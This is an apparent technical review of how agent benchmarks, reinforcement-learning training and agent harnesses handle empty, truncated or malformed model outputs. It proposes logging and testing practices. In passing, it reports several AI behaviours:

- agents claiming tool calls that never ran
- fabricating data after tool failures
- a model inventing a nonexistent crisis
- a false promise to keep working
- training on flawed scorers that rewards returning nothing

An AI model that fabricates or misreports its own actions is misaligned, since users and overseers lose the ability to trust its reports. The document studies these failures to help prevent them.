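The empty agent would also have beaten some newer models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 14 runs on 50 public airline tasks, and at least seven scored below the empty agent's 38%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54.0%, but GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 30.0% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10.0%. A model can therefore lose marks by trying to help when an empty reply would have passed, even though a silent agent would fail every airline customer with a legitimate request.

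The same benchmark also scores good agents too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the logs of airline runs and looked at how often a model solved a task in all five attempts. They concluded that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of the best models' ability on this measure. *Benchmark*, a page from the leaderboard project, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original tasks and refers readers to a version without them.

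Sierra has revised the benchmark twice. For τ²-bench, released in 2025, it audited the simulated customers and fixed faults such as conversations that ended too early. For τ³-bench, released in March 2026, it applied community fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

Some benchmark tasks still seem to give agents credit for doing nothing. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) tested the scoring programs for 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench on the reference solution, an empty run that did nothing, and solutions with one small mistake. In 24 airline tasks, the reference solution didn't change the database. For one of these, the scoring program also checked the agent's messages for required information. For the other 23, it had nothing else to check, so the empty run got full marks. It is unclear whether the tested copy of τ²-bench included all the fixes from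 March.

The problem arises only in tasks where changing nothing can be correct. Zhang and colleagues also tested empty runs on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs real software, and on 72 command-line tasks. Every empty run failed, as expected when the task is to fix or build something.

A benchmark can avoid rewarding an agent that does nothing by checking what the agent told the customer as well as the database. It could also pair each forbidden request with a similar permitted one and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, since an agent that does nothing would always fail the permitted one. The easiest measure is to run a do-nothing agent and publish its score with the others. Readers would then know that 40% on the airline tasks is close to the do-nothing score, while 40% on software repair requires actual repairs.

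### Benchmarks that count format failures separately

A benchmark can avoid much of the argument over scoring by publishing how each run ended. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this early on in *AgentBench* (2023), which tested models in eight environments. They sorted runs into five categories:

- **Complete:** the run ended normally, whether or not the answer was right.
- **Context limit exceeded:** the conversation became too long for the model.
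- **Invalid format:** the reply didn't follow the required format.
- **Invalid action:** the format was right, but the environment didn't allow the action.
- **Task limit exceeded:** the agent used up its rounds or began to repeat itself.

Averaged over the models, invalid formats ended 53.3% of the database runs, and invalid actions ended 64.1% of the simulated household runs. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since such failures were rare in the much newer GameWorld study. The categories are still useful because they separate failures that need different remedies, but there is no separate category for refusals or empty replies.

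*Taxi* (2026) presents a method for analyzing agents' logs and applies it to four agents that used the same harness to check 2,737 warnings from a security scanner. Gemini 3 Pro wrote malformed tool calls in 303 steps, or about one for every nine warnings, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 245. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51% of the counted failures were searches that found nothing, which is an ordinary result of a valid call. A single count of tool errors would have combined these searches with the malformed calls.

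*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, separates calls that break the tool's schema from calls with wrong arguments. Its tables for three groups of airline tests show a total of 97 argument errors and 12 schema errors. Strictly enforcing the schema would therefore have prevented only a small part of the faulty calls in these tests.

A pass rate alone shows none of this. In earlier studies that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool-use errors accounted for more than 50% of failed tasks in some cases, and adding missing tools often raised scores by more than 10%. They also found that evaluators had scored refusals as failures, whether the model declined openly or stopped engaging. A model that refuses a dangerous task then gets the same mark as one that can't do it, although a safety evaluator would want to treat the two very differently.

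### Is format part of the ability?

Whether to count unusable runs as failures or leave them out depends partly on whether the benchmark is meant to test writing in the right format. In a footnote on text answers, Zhu and colleagues say they consider it a true failure when a model breaks a format the user has specified. This view is persuasive for agents. If a model writes a `delete_file` call that doesn't parse, the file isn't deleted, however well the model understood the request, and the company using the model still pays for the reply.

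In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) argue instead that following a format is an important ability but shouldn't affect a measurement of knowledge or mathematics. They gave 36 open models questions from 15 existing tests and asked them to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. A simple program looked for this label and compared the answer with the correct one. A language model separately judged whether each reply was right, and it agreed with human judges in 97.5% of a sample.

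In mathematics, the program couldn't find an answer in more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies. It scored the model 30.4 percentage points lower than the language-model judge did, and the missing label or other parsing failures accounted for 29.0 of those points. On average, the model fell 13 places among the 36 models. The much smaller Llama-3 8B lost only 0.8 points to parsing failures, so the difference between the two models' scores reflects how they format answers more than how well they do mathematics.

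Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the multiple-choice tests and lost 23.8 points, only 0.5 of which came from parsing. It lost the rest because the grading program found its answers but wrongly marked them incorrect. A benchmark that counts unparseable replies would not catch this error, because the replies were usable.

Whether a format error should count against the agent depends on what the format is for. The label "Final answer:" was there only to help the grading program, and a person reading the reply would not have needed it. In actual use, a program has to read the agent's tool calls, so it is fair to count a malformed one against the agent. Even so, the model and the harness share responsibility for the error, because the failure rate can depend on the interface, as it did in GameWorld.

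This suggests that a benchmark of a finished product should use the product's own harness and count unusable runs as failures. A benchmark meant to measure planning or mathematical ability should give each model an interface it can use, state the required format in the task, and check whether the ranking stays the same with a more tolerant parser. In either case, the three counts (60 solved, 25 wrong and 15 unusable) are more informative than any single percentage, because readers can apply whichever scoring rule fits their purpose.

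### The same choice in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. An unusable attempt can get zero reward, get a penalty, or be left out of the training data.

A common method compares attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* gets reward *rᵢ* and the average reward in the group is *r̄*, its advantage is

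*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *r̄*

Many versions also divide this by the spread of the rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which four are correct (reward 1), two are wrong (reward 0) and two are unusable.

| Unusable attempts get | Correct | Wrong | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
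| A reward of −1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| No place in the group | +0.33 | −0.67 | No update |

If an unreadable reply gets zero reward, the model receives the same signal as for a wrong answer. A penalty pushes it much harder toward readable replies, which can be useful early in training, when it rarely solves anything. If six attempts are wrong and two are unreadable, zero reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing. The penalty gives the wrong attempts an advantage of +0.25, which teaches the model to write readable replies but also reinforces six wrong answers.

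Leaving attempts out of training updates makes the most sense when the failure is weak evidence of their quality. A long solution may have been correct until it hit the token limit. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested this case in *DAPO* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with their basic training method, and 36% when they also excluded truncated attempts from the updates.

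Excluding truncated attempts has an obvious weakness, because the model pays no price for never finishing. Yu and colleagues also tried a penalty that grows with length. For a reply of *L* tokens, it was

- 0 if *L* ≤ 16,384
- (16,384 − *L*) / 4,096 if 16,384 < *L* ≤ 20,480
- −1 if the reply ran past 20,480

The training program penalizes long replies before they reach the length limit. For example, it subtracts half a point from the correctness reward for a reply of 18,432 tokens. Adding this penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%, and the full method reached 50%. Yu and colleagues added the changes one after another, so these gains might have been different in another order.

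Missing actions raise a related problem for models that use tools over several turns. In *SimpleTIR* (2025), Xue, Zheng and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. They call a turn "void" if it contains neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer. They excluded any attempt with a void turn from the training update, including its good turns. They argue that tool results can push a model into unfamiliar text, where it starts to write very improbable tokens, and that void turns are a convenient sign of this. Training on such tokens can produce extremely large updates and make the process unstable.

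Starting from a 7-billion-parameter base model, SimpleTIR reached 50.5% on the same competition, compared with 22.1% for a version trained on text alone. Most of that difference can't be credited to the filter, because only SimpleTIR could run code. The filter also doesn't directly penalize void turns. The model learns to avoid them only because every attempt that training reinforces is free of them.

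In2AI's training program for the MindGames competition penalized the steps in which the model made a format or rule error. It left out only steps whose result could not be observed, such as a valid Codenames clue after which the teammate's reply failed to parse. The model was therefore penalized for its own errors but not for its partner's, a distinction that a rule dropping every failed game does not make.

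The resulting 8-billion-parameter model ranked first in both divisions of the track that combined Colonel Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames. In the small-model division, it made no errors in 98 Blotto games and made errors in 4 of 69 Codenames games. The team also changed several other parts of the training, so the result shows that penalties for format errors can work in a strong system, but not how much they contributed.

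Credit for doing nothing is a more serious problem in training. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that improves itself against a flawed scoring program will optimize for the flaw. Suppose a model passes 60% of the time when it tries to handle requests the airline forbids, because it sometimes changes a ticket it shouldn't. An empty reply always passes. In a group of five real attempts and three empty replies, the average reward would be 0.75. Each empty reply would have an advantage of +0.25 and the real attempts would average −0.15, so training on these tasks would teach the model to return nothing.

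## Silent continuation in long-running deployments

Benchmarks and training programs score every run, so someone may notice a strange result. An agent that works overnight on a company's servers may have no such check. If a reply is unusable and the harness hides this by default, the agent or its environment can continue with no visible sign of failure. The harm from this silent continuation is small if the next step corrects the mistake, but can be large if hundreds of later steps build on it.

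### Silent errors in 255 bug reports

Chen and colleagues used bug reports to count failures between model and harness. They started with all 32,373 issues users had filed in the public trackers of Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI up to April 2026. Keyword filters left 18,161 bug reports, of which 11,288 involved a request to a model. The researchers read the 3,037 that had enough discussion to judge the cause. In 255 of these (8.4%), the bug appeared only because the harness mishandled a particular response from the model.

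| Symptom | What the user sees | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | A normal-looking result that is wrong | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | A session that ends or can't continue | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Error in the output | An error message where an answer should be | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Retry loop | The same action again and again | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
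| Hang | No visible progress | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Silent errors are the largest group, at 42% of the bugs. In Codex issue 6562, for example, the agent reported that it had started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. The report looked fine, so the user could only discover the problem by comparing the report with the log.

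Most of the 108 silent errors (72), though, began with a reply that the harness could read but in which the model had ignored an instruction or made something up. Across the study, 134 bugs began with a reply in the wrong format, an unexpected tool argument, an empty reply or a wrong tool name. Only 31 of these (23%) were silent, compared with 83% of the bugs that began with an ignored instruction or a fabrication. The categories overlap a little. For example, the study counts the false promise to keep working in Codex issue 10828 as a fabrication, although the reply also lacked an action.

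How visible a failure is depends heavily on the harness. When the model's reply didn't match the format that the parser expected, LangChain crashed in 18 of 23 cases, while half of CrewAI's 16 cases and all seven Codex cases were silent. When tool arguments were unexpected, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, while 13 of Gemini CLI's 29 cases became retry loops. The projects also use different models, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

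These counts describe bugs that people noticed, reported and discussed, so they probably make silent errors look rarer than they are. A crash also gives users an error message to search for, which leads them to the same discussion. LangChain's "Could not parse LLM output" crash drew 81 comments and more engagement than any other bug in the study.

The rules for "enough discussion" also differed between projects. A Codex or Gemini CLI issue needed either a linked code change or comments from three people besides the reporter. A LangChain issue needed both, and a CrewAI issue needed a linked change and one other commenter. LangChain's high share of crashes may partly reflect its stricter rule. The two researchers divided most of the issues between them, so usually only one person assigned the first label. The study does not cover closed products such as Claude Code.

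We can't tell from the study how often runs fail silently, because it has no count of the runs that went well. It does show that these bugs can last. Developers had merged a change to the harness for 62 of the 255 bugs, and for only one of the 12 that began with an empty reply.

### How rare failures add up

Let *e* be the probability that a step has an unusable output that the harness doesn't resolve, and suppose that steps fail independently. The probability that a run of *n* steps contains at least one such failure is

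*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If 1% of steps fail, a run of 200 steps has an 87% chance of containing a failure. One independent retry per step would lower the failure rate per step to 0.01% and the chance for the whole run to about 2%, though real retries often help less.

The position of the first failure matters too, since every later step may depend on it. On average, the number of steps that come after the first failure is

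*n* − (1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*) / *e*

where a run without any failure counts as zero. With *e* at 1% and *n* at 200, this gives 113 steps, so more than half of an average run takes place after the first unresolved failure. With the independent retry, the average falls to two steps.

An agent that runs continuously has a much larger *n*. Suppose a harness wakes an agent every half hour and each check takes five steps, for a total of 7,200 steps in 30 days. If 0.1% of steps fail, the agent will produce about seven unusable outputs in that time, and the chance of at least one is 99.9%. If the harness retries each failed step once, and retries fail independently at the same rate, the chance that any step still has no usable output falls to 0.7%.

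The damage also depends on how quickly something corrects the error. Suppose that in each step after a hidden failure there is a probability *c* that the agent or the harness finds and fixes the problem, for instance by listing a folder again. Over a long run, the share of steps that the agent takes with an uncorrected error behind it approaches

*e* / (*e* + *c*)

This share is about 9% if *e* is 1% and *c* is 10%, and 50% if both are 1%. A harness that can't make failures rarer can therefore still limit their effect by checking the environment more often.

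### How one hidden default spreads

Suppose the log-file agent has to copy three old logs to an archive before deleting them. The reply containing the copy command hits the token limit, so the harness runs nothing, but it keeps the model's text in the conversation and fills in the missing result with "(completed with no output)". Joshi recommends this kind of message for commands that ran and printed nothing, but here it is false.

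The history now shows a request followed by an apparent success, so the model deletes the originals and reports that it has archived and deleted three files. Later the conversation grows too long, and the harness replaces its older part with a summary that repeats the report but omits the cut-off command and its stop reason. The next night's run starts from this summary, which gives the model no reason to check the archive. The harness wrote the only false entry in the history, and every step after the first was reasonable given that history.

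Harnesses do write false entries of this kind. When Joshi tested Crewroom, it reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and finished. In another test, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately recorded "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end in all three trials. In both cases the tool had started, and the history showed a completed action as unfinished, the reverse of the error in the archive example. A model that acts on this history may repeat an action that has already taken effect. For calls interrupted by a crash, Joshi recommends the entry "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

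An experiment on failing tools suggests why a plausible entry is more dangerous than an obvious error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with inserted faults. They then kept the fault in the same place and changed only the content returned to the agent, to isolate its effect.

| What the tool returned | Correct answers | Wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact |
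|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no sign of a problem | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% |

The agents usually accepted partial or malformed data straight away, repeating the call at most once in 91% of the main runs with such a fault. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". Telling the agents never to make up values reduced fabrication overall but not when data was partial, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing. The study didn't test unusable model outputs, but a harness that writes "nothing ran" after a failed call will probably mislead the model less than one that writes an ordinary-looking result.

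Text from a harness can shape a model's later replies. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a deployed personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, the system sent the user an automatic alert and stored it in the chat as an ordinary assistant message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a privacy setting on the computer.

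In the other incident, a bad character in some collected text cut a request short, and the request failed with an error. A logging function then wrote the error message where the model's notes should have gone. A later step passed these errors to another model and asked it to find connections. That model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. The error message had taken the place of the missing notes, so every later program had readable text to work with.

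Summaries make these errors harder to trace. Joshi recommends that after each summary the harness add back the facts it measured itself, such as changed files, open tasks and failing commands. This would help with cases like Codex issue 5957, where the summary left out the agent's earlier edits. It would help with a hidden default only if the harness had recorded that default. Some harnesses also blank out old tool results to save space. Joshi suggests instead keeping one line for each, such as "ran X, exit 0, 40 lines", so that a later reader can at least check whether a command ran.

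### When nobody is watching

A person at the keyboard may notice within seconds that an agent has gone quiet. Joshi calls a turn "watched" if a person is there to answer questions and "unwatched" otherwise. An unwatched turn that asks for permission could wait forever, so Joshi wants the harness to refuse the action at once and tell the model that nobody is there. He also suggests that when a provider fails, the harness keep retrying for about ten minutes in a watched turn and an hour or more in an unwatched one.

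Scheduled agents have a further problem, because doing nothing is often the correct result. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, has a "heartbeat" feature that by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model replies with the marker `HEARTBEAT_OK`. The harness removes the marker and discards the reply if no more than 300 characters remain. This spares the user up to 48 unnecessary messages a day.

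OpenClaw could discard a real warning if the model includes the heartbeat marker in it. For example, if a model wrote "HEARTBEAT_OK. I could not open the log folder.", the harness would drop the reply because the warning is far shorter than 300 characters. OpenClaw tells models to leave the marker out of alerts, but the user is protected only if the model follows that instruction. By default, even a correctly formatted alert is not sent to any outside channel until someone chooses a destination.

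This kind of failure happened with Wu's assistant, which used OpenClaw. After finishing a task, the agent saved its notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, apparently without any sign that the name was special. The framework reads that file as instructions for the heartbeat. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every message from the user with only the marker, which the harness removed, so the user received nothing. According to Wu, every component was working as designed.

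Other products treat silence differently. The Codex app can run recurring tasks in the background and, according to OpenAI's *Automations*, automatically archives a task if there is nothing to report. Hermes, an agent described in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, can also end a scheduled check with a silence marker, but it still shows failures and requests for approval. If the model answers a person's message with only the marker, Hermes asks the person to try again, which would have exposed the fault in Wu's assistant at the first message. The number of completed heartbeats mainly shows that the timer is working, and Nous Research warns that it is "not proof of a successful model response".

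GitHub's agents, which do routine work on software projects, have to report explicitly when there is nothing to do. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists a `noop` tool for this, along with separate tools for reporting a missing tool or missing data, and all three are always available. A run that calls no output tool can then count as a failure. According to a reminder that GitHub supplies to these agents, included in Apache's *Fix issue triage github action (#13312)*, this is "the most common cause of safe-output workflow failures". Some of these failures are probably false alarms, where the agent finished its analysis but forgot the last call. Such false alarms are acceptable in an unattended job, because the alternative is to assume that an empty reply means there was nothing to do.

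Silence can also come from the programs around the agent. The table lists further incidents from Wu's deployment.

| What went wrong | What hid it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The request to the model for a weekly review failed | A fallback filled the review with leftover headings, and the status file recorded that the model had written it | Weeks |
| 67 automatic checks had their code under the wrong field name | The checks ran an empty piece of code and passed | Months |
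| The operating system blocked a backup and the tools for diagnosing it | The tools returned nothing, and the harness recorded this as normal | 60 days |

The weekly review is the closest of these cases to a substituted action, because the fallback produced output in the expected form and the record listed the wrong source. A safety check that returns nothing should not count as approval, because a check that crashed, timed out or never ran also returns nothing.

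Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu included only failures that had already escaped the tests, so the incidents don't show how many others the tests caught. The figures also come from a single system with an unusually attentive owner, who wrote up the incidents with the help of an AI model. The incidents are good evidence that silent failures happen and can last for weeks, but they don't show how common such failures are.

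Evaluations also run unattended. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes one in which the model rejected a setting in every request. The harness suppressed the error and recorded each task as failed after exactly one request. The log of the finished run looked plausible, and someone reading only the scores would have concluded that the model couldn't do the tasks.

### When a deadline acts for the agent

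Some environments apply their own default when an agent doesn't act. *Designing for LLM Failure* describes a poker agent that plays on a blockchain, a shared ledger on which programs enforce the rules of the game. If the agent doesn't act before its turn expires, for example because the harness is still waiting for a better reply, it automatically folds and loses its stake.

Models failed to produce a valid action in roughly 10% to 30% of their decisions, depending on the model and provider. Sometimes they wrote text with no tool call, or chose an action such as "all-in" that the game's program doesn't recognize. When one prompt required exactly one tool call and no text, Claude replied that it understood the instructions but made no tool call. Letting the models reason first made valid calls more likely.

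When a reply has no valid action, the harness uses a hand-written strategy instead of asking the model again. The strategy chooses an action based on the cards and the bets, and takes microseconds to run. It has the same settings for aggression and caution as the model's prompt, so an agent that is supposed to play aggressively still does so when the model fails. This makes the play more consistent but the substitution harder for an observer to notice. The agent logs the model's reasoning next to the action it submitted, which would let a researcher check for mismatches between the two.

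If the game also rejects the hand-written strategy's move, the harness calls any bet it faces and otherwise checks (passes without betting). This rule is meant only to produce a legal action, and it can be much worse than folding, because the agent will call a large bet however bad its hand is.

Whether a retry makes sense depends on the time left. If *D* seconds remain and each reply takes *t* seconds, the harness can make at most *D*/*t* attempts, rounded down. According to the post, a retry takes two to five seconds. At five seconds per reply, six attempts fit in 30 seconds, but only one fits in eight. Even at a 30% failure rate, two independent attempts would both fail only 9% of the time, so never retrying seems too strict when there is time. A late reply can also be well-formed but out of date, because another player may have moved while the model was generating it.

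The developer estimated the failure rates and didn't report how many hands the agent lost by running out of time. The agent also gets its funds from a "faucet", which on blockchains usually gives out free test money. The case therefore shows how a deadline changes a harness's design, but it is weaker evidence of actual financial loss.

A hypothetical trading agent would face the same problem. It is supposed to sell its shares before the market closes at 4:00 p.m., but at 3:59 its reply is empty. If the harness does nothing, the agent keeps the shares overnight and loses money if their price falls. Repeating the last action could be worse if the agent had just bought more shares. Selling everything by default would work at 3:59, but at 10:00 a.m. it would turn one malformed reply into an unnecessary sale. The harness would need the deadline as well as the last action to choose a suitable default.

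### Stopping or carrying on

The archive example makes a strong case for stopping. If the harness had stopped after the cut-off copy command, the person would have found three old logs still in place and an unfinished task. Instead, the harness continued and destroyed the only copies. Stopping is generally better when later steps rely on the missing action and have permanent effects, because each further step adds to the damage and makes the original failure harder to find.

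But stopping can also do harm, especially when nobody is there to restart the program. In Wu's deployment, a monitoring script was supposed to warn the owner about problems with the assistant. It was set to abort on any error, a common precaution. When a text-processing tool hit an invalid character, the script stopped, and it stayed down for seven days because no other program was watching it. If it had skipped the bad text and reported the error, the owner would have lost one piece of information instead of a week of monitoring. The failure began in ordinary software, but a harness that ends its loop on an unreadable model output would create the same gap.

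The usefulness of a stop also depends on whether someone is notified. Wu describes a nine-hour outage of the program that connected the assistant to its messaging channels. Three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked the notifications, including those on the channel for emergencies. The program meant to keep the connection alive wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking whether the restart had worked.

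A harness can stop part of an agent's work and let the rest continue. GitHub lets an agent mark one requested operation as dependent on another. If the earlier operation fails, is skipped or is canceled, the dependent operation fails without running, while unrelated operations continue. Under this rule, the log-file agent would skip the deletion if the copy failed, but it could still send its nightly report on disk space. The rule can't reverse operations that have already succeeded, and it works only if the agent declares the dependency. When the agent submits a request, it gets an identifier that confirms only that GitHub has recorded the request, so the agent can't mistake it for proof that the operation ran.

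An agent that continues also needs an acceptable way to report that it couldn't finish. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on online services that returned normal-looking but wrong results. When the harness attached a warning to a suspect count, the agents still reported the count in 64.4% of runs. A short addition to the prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2% among runs with a warning. These were tool failures, so the effect may differ in size when the model's own output is unusable. Still, an agent that receives a clear error message may well give a result if it isn't allowed to answer any other way.

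## Choosing, testing and reporting a default

Many of the failures in the previous sections happened because nobody had decided what the harness should do with an unusable reply, so nobody had tested it. Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* is probably the most explicit attempt to write these decisions down. It divides harness design into 30 decisions, from how a turn ends to who may approve a command. For each, it lists the options and their drawbacks, a rule that should hold whichever option the builder picks, the cases that tend to break the rule, and a test.

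### Five rules and one harness

Five of the rules apply directly to unusable outputs. Joshi turned the 30 decisions into a checklist and applied it to his own harness, Crewroom.

| Rule | Result in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| Every turn ends with exactly one recorded reason | Failed, because a reply that broke off without a stop reason counted as complete |
| Every tool call gets exactly one result, matched by its ID | Held |
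| Retries have a stated limit, and the person sees the true count | Held for empty replies, failed for an overloaded provider |
| A repair never changes what a call means | Held in scripted tests, but no repair came up in real runs |
| A refusal never appears as an answer, and none of its unstarted calls run | Failed, because Crewroom reported a refusal as an empty reply |

Of the 30 items, 11 passed, 14 failed, and 5 were not tested. A single counterexample was enough to fail an item, and the 14 failures came from 12 distinct observations. Joshi scored the harness without a second rater and ran most scenarios once, in a mode that takes one prompt and has no chat window. The failures are good evidence, because a builder has little reason to invent them. The 11 passes are weaker evidence, and nobody else can rerun the tests because Joshi has not published the scripts.

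The rules are similarly limited because they come from building Crewroom and trying ten other harnesses, whose versions Joshi did not record. We can't tell from the self-assessment how often other harnesses break the rules, but it does show that a builder can write a sensible rule, believe the harness follows it, and discover within a few test runs that it doesn't.

### Testing with a scripted provider

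A real model won't reliably return a malformed call when a tester needs one. The tester can instead use a scripted provider, a small program that accepts the same requests as a model provider but returns replies the tester wrote in advance. The one in Joshi's self-assessment had about 170 lines. A script lists one reply per request, for example an empty reply, then half a tool call, then a valid call. The tester connects the harness to this program and checks what the harness ran, what it sent next, what it logged and how the turn ended. A fake clock replaces real time, so several minutes of waiting pass in milliseconds.

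The table applies this to the log-file agent. In this example, the harness makes up to three attempts and the agent has the tools `list_files`, `delete_file` and `move_file`. A builder may prefer other limits, but needs to decide what the harness does in every case listed.

| Scripted reply | What runs | What the model receives next | Log entry | End reason if it keeps happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
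| Nothing, with a normal stop reason | Nothing | The same request | Missing action, attempt 1 of 3 | Failed: empty replies |
| Hidden reasoning only, stopped by the length limit | Nothing | The same request with a higher limit | Truncated before any action, with the token count | Failed: length limit |
| A `delete_file` call that stops after `/var/log/app/` at the length limit | Nothing | The same request with a higher limit | Truncated call, with the fragment | Failed: length limit |
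| A complete-looking sentence with no stop reason | Nothing | The same request | Truncated, stream closed early | Failed: connection |
| A call with an unclosed quotation mark and a normal stop reason | Nothing | "Nothing ran. The path has no closing quotation mark. Send the call again." | Malformed action, with the raw text | Failed: unreadable calls |
| A call to `remove_file` | Nothing | "Nothing ran. No tool has that name." and the list of tools | Invalid action, unknown tool | Failed: invalid calls |
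| A labeled refusal that also contains a `delete_file` call | Nothing | Nothing | Refusal, with its text | Refused |
| A valid call, after which the tool returns "permission denied" | The deletion attempt, once | The tool's error | Valid action, tool error | None, because the turn continues |

The last row is a control, in which the model's action is valid but the tool fails. A harness that applies a default there misclassifies a tool failure as an unusable output.

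Each retry rule needs more than one test script. If a rule allows three attempts, the tester should script one, two and three bad replies, with a valid call at the end of each script. The first two scripts should end with a deletion and the third with a recorded failure. The tester should also check the log folder after every script. Crewroom reported commands as stopped while they were still running, and a test that checked only the report would have passed.

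Tests may miss mistakes, so Joshi planted small ones in a copy of the code to see whether the tests would catch them. One changed a retry value from four to three, and another swapped the results of two parallel calls. The tests caught both. A builder can check the tests for a default in the same way, such as by making the harness treat an empty reply as a finished turn. If every test still passes, the tests need a script that covers empty replies.

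A harness that supports several providers should also run each script in every provider's format. Crewroom's harness did not do this. Of the four formats, one accounted for 114 of its 187 scripted failure runs and another for only 4. The mislabeled refusal appeared on a route other than Crewroom's main one.

Scripted replies can test the harness, but only runs with a real model show how it responds to an error message or a nudge. In one of Joshi's trials, a small model wrote its closing message twice in 3 of 10 runs. When it was instructed not to repeat itself, the problem still occurred in 5 of 10 runs. A harness rule that controlled what appeared on screen removed the problem in all 10. Ten runs are too few to show that the instruction made the problem worse, but enough to show that it didn't fix it. Joshi also recommends measuring such guards again when the model changes, because a nudge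 that helps a weak model may interrupt a stronger one that doesn't need it.

In an evaluation, the scripted test should also cover the analysis code. Suppose a fake player in a Prisoner's Dilemma returns nothing in 20% of rounds and cooperates in 80% of the others, and the harness enters DEFECT for the empty replies. The log will show 64% cooperation. The final report should show 80% cooperation among valid replies, 20% unusable replies, and a possible range of 64% to 84% for all decisions. A second fake player that never answers should produce "no data" rather than a rate of zero. That test would probably have caught the mistake that made two models in the strategic-games study appear to have stopped bluffing.

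### What to record for each action

An analyst can recover from a badly chosen default if the log contains enough information, and six fields are enough in most cases. The example is one move in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Field | Example | What it helps an analyst find out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of every attempt | Three empty texts | Whether the parser missed an action |
| Stop reason and token count | Length limit, 1,024 of 1,024 tokens | Whether the limit cut the model off |
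| Parse result | No action, truncated | Which check failed |
| Number of attempts | 3 | Whether the move was the model's first answer |
| Executed action | DEFECT | What the other player responded to |
| Validity | Substituted by the harness | Whether the move belongs in the model's cooperation rate |

The validity field shouldn't depend only on whether the reply was empty. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's corrected study, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), counts a move as valid if the recorded action matches the one recoverable from the raw reply. In its prediction game, 65% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's moves failed this test, although none of the model's replies was empty. The harness had overwritten most of those moves with constants.

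This test still accepts some doubtful moves. Another 12.5% of the model's moves in that game came from replies that were cut off but still contained the recorded action, so an analyst also needs the stop reason. A yes-or-no field also can't represent a repaired action, which comes partly from the model and partly from the harness. A field with three values (chosen by the model, repaired, substituted) would distinguish these cases.

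A harness should log an action before starting it if the action has effects outside the harness. Otherwise, a crash could leave a file deleted with no record of the call. This is one of Joshi's rules, and Crewroom passed his test of it. After he killed the program mid-command and restarted it, the history still contained the call, and the model received a message that the outcome was unknown.

Leaving a field out of a log can make a class of failures impossible to study. Joshi counted failure events in logs from about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom. The logs contained 320 completed turns and 43 error messages that the person had seen. None of the messages had an error code, so Joshi couldn't tell whether they came from empty replies, dropped connections or something else.

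Some information applies to the whole run rather than to a single action, including the versions of the model and the harness, the token limit, the retry rule and the default. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions are spread across the benchmark, the harness and the provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the model received. They also want the log to include the grading program's input and result. A reader could use these to find out why an empty run passed a do-nothing task.

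### What to publish

Few readers will open the logs, so the published results need three further pieces of information.

An evaluation should first report the rate of unusable replies for each model and condition, before any fallback. Jain and Kumar do this well in their study of Ludo. Qwen-Plus made illegal moves in 4% of positions on average, but the rate was 43% in positions where the dice roll could carry a piece past the finish and at most 3% in every other category. The average alone would have hidden the high rate in that one category. If the harness retries, the evaluation should give the rate for first attempts and the rate that remains after retries.

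Readers also need to know the exact default, not just that "we handled invalid responses", because the same failed reply can be counted as cooperation in one study and defection in another.

Finally, the evaluation should give its main results under at least two treatments of the lost decisions. For a study with 1,000 decisions, this takes only a few sentences:

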